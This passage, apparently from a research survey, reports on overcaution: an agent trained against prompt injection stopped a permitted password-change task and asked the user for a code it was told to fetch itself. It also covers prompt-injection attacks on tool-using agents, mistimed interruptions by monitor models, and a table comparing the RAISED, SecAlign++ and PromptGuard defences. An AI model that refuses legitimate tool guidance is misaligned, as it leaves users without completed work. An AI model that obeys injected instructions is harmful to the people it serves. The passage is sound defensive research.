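Monitors can also step in for the wrong reason or at the wrong time. In *PASTABench* (2026), models that watched an agent's log correctly identified the risk in 55% of cases on average. Many interrupted too early because of harmless signs, and even the model with the best timing chose the ideal moment in only 41% of cases.

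Teaching an agent to distrust its tool outputs can also keep it from finishing legitimate tasks. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that needed a verification code to change a password. The undefended model fetched the code with its tools and finished the job. After training against prompt injection, the model stopped and asked the user for the code, although its instructions were to complete the task without further help. Dhouib and colleagues suggest that such training often penalises following instructions in tool outputs and gives little reward for following legitimate ones.

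The paper's own method, RAISED, has the model generate tasks that require following legitimate guidance from tools. It then trains a copy of the model to respond to poisoned tool outputs as the original responds to clean ones. The table compares RAISED with a filter (PromptGuard 2) and an earlier training method (SecAlign++) on Gemma-4-12B. AgentDyn is a benchmark in which tool outputs may also contain instructions that the agent must follow.

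| | AgentDojo, tasks completed without attacks | AgentDojo, successful attacks | AgentDyn, tasks completed without attacks | AgentDyn, successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.5% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 84.5% | 16.1% | 60.0% | 37.9% |
| SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 1.1% | 45.6% | 1.0% |
| RAISED | 83.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

SecAlign++ stopped nearly all attacks but reduced Gemma's task completion by 7 percentage points on AgentDojo and 16 on AgentDyn. The loss depends on the model, since Nemotron, the other model in the main comparison, lost less than 3 points on AgentDyn and none on AgentDojo. RAISED avoided most of this loss for Gemma, so a model can resist injected instructions without ignoring legitimate ones. The filter seems harmless when there are no attacks, but under attack it reduced task completion on AgentDojo from 64.0% to 42.9%. However, the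 attackers in these tests didn't adapt their text to the defended model.

It can be dangerous for the paying agent to ignore legitimate guidance. In the earlier *DEPUTYBENCH* task, an agent that ignored the change notice would apply the supervisor's old limit and approve a payment it should refer to the finance manager.
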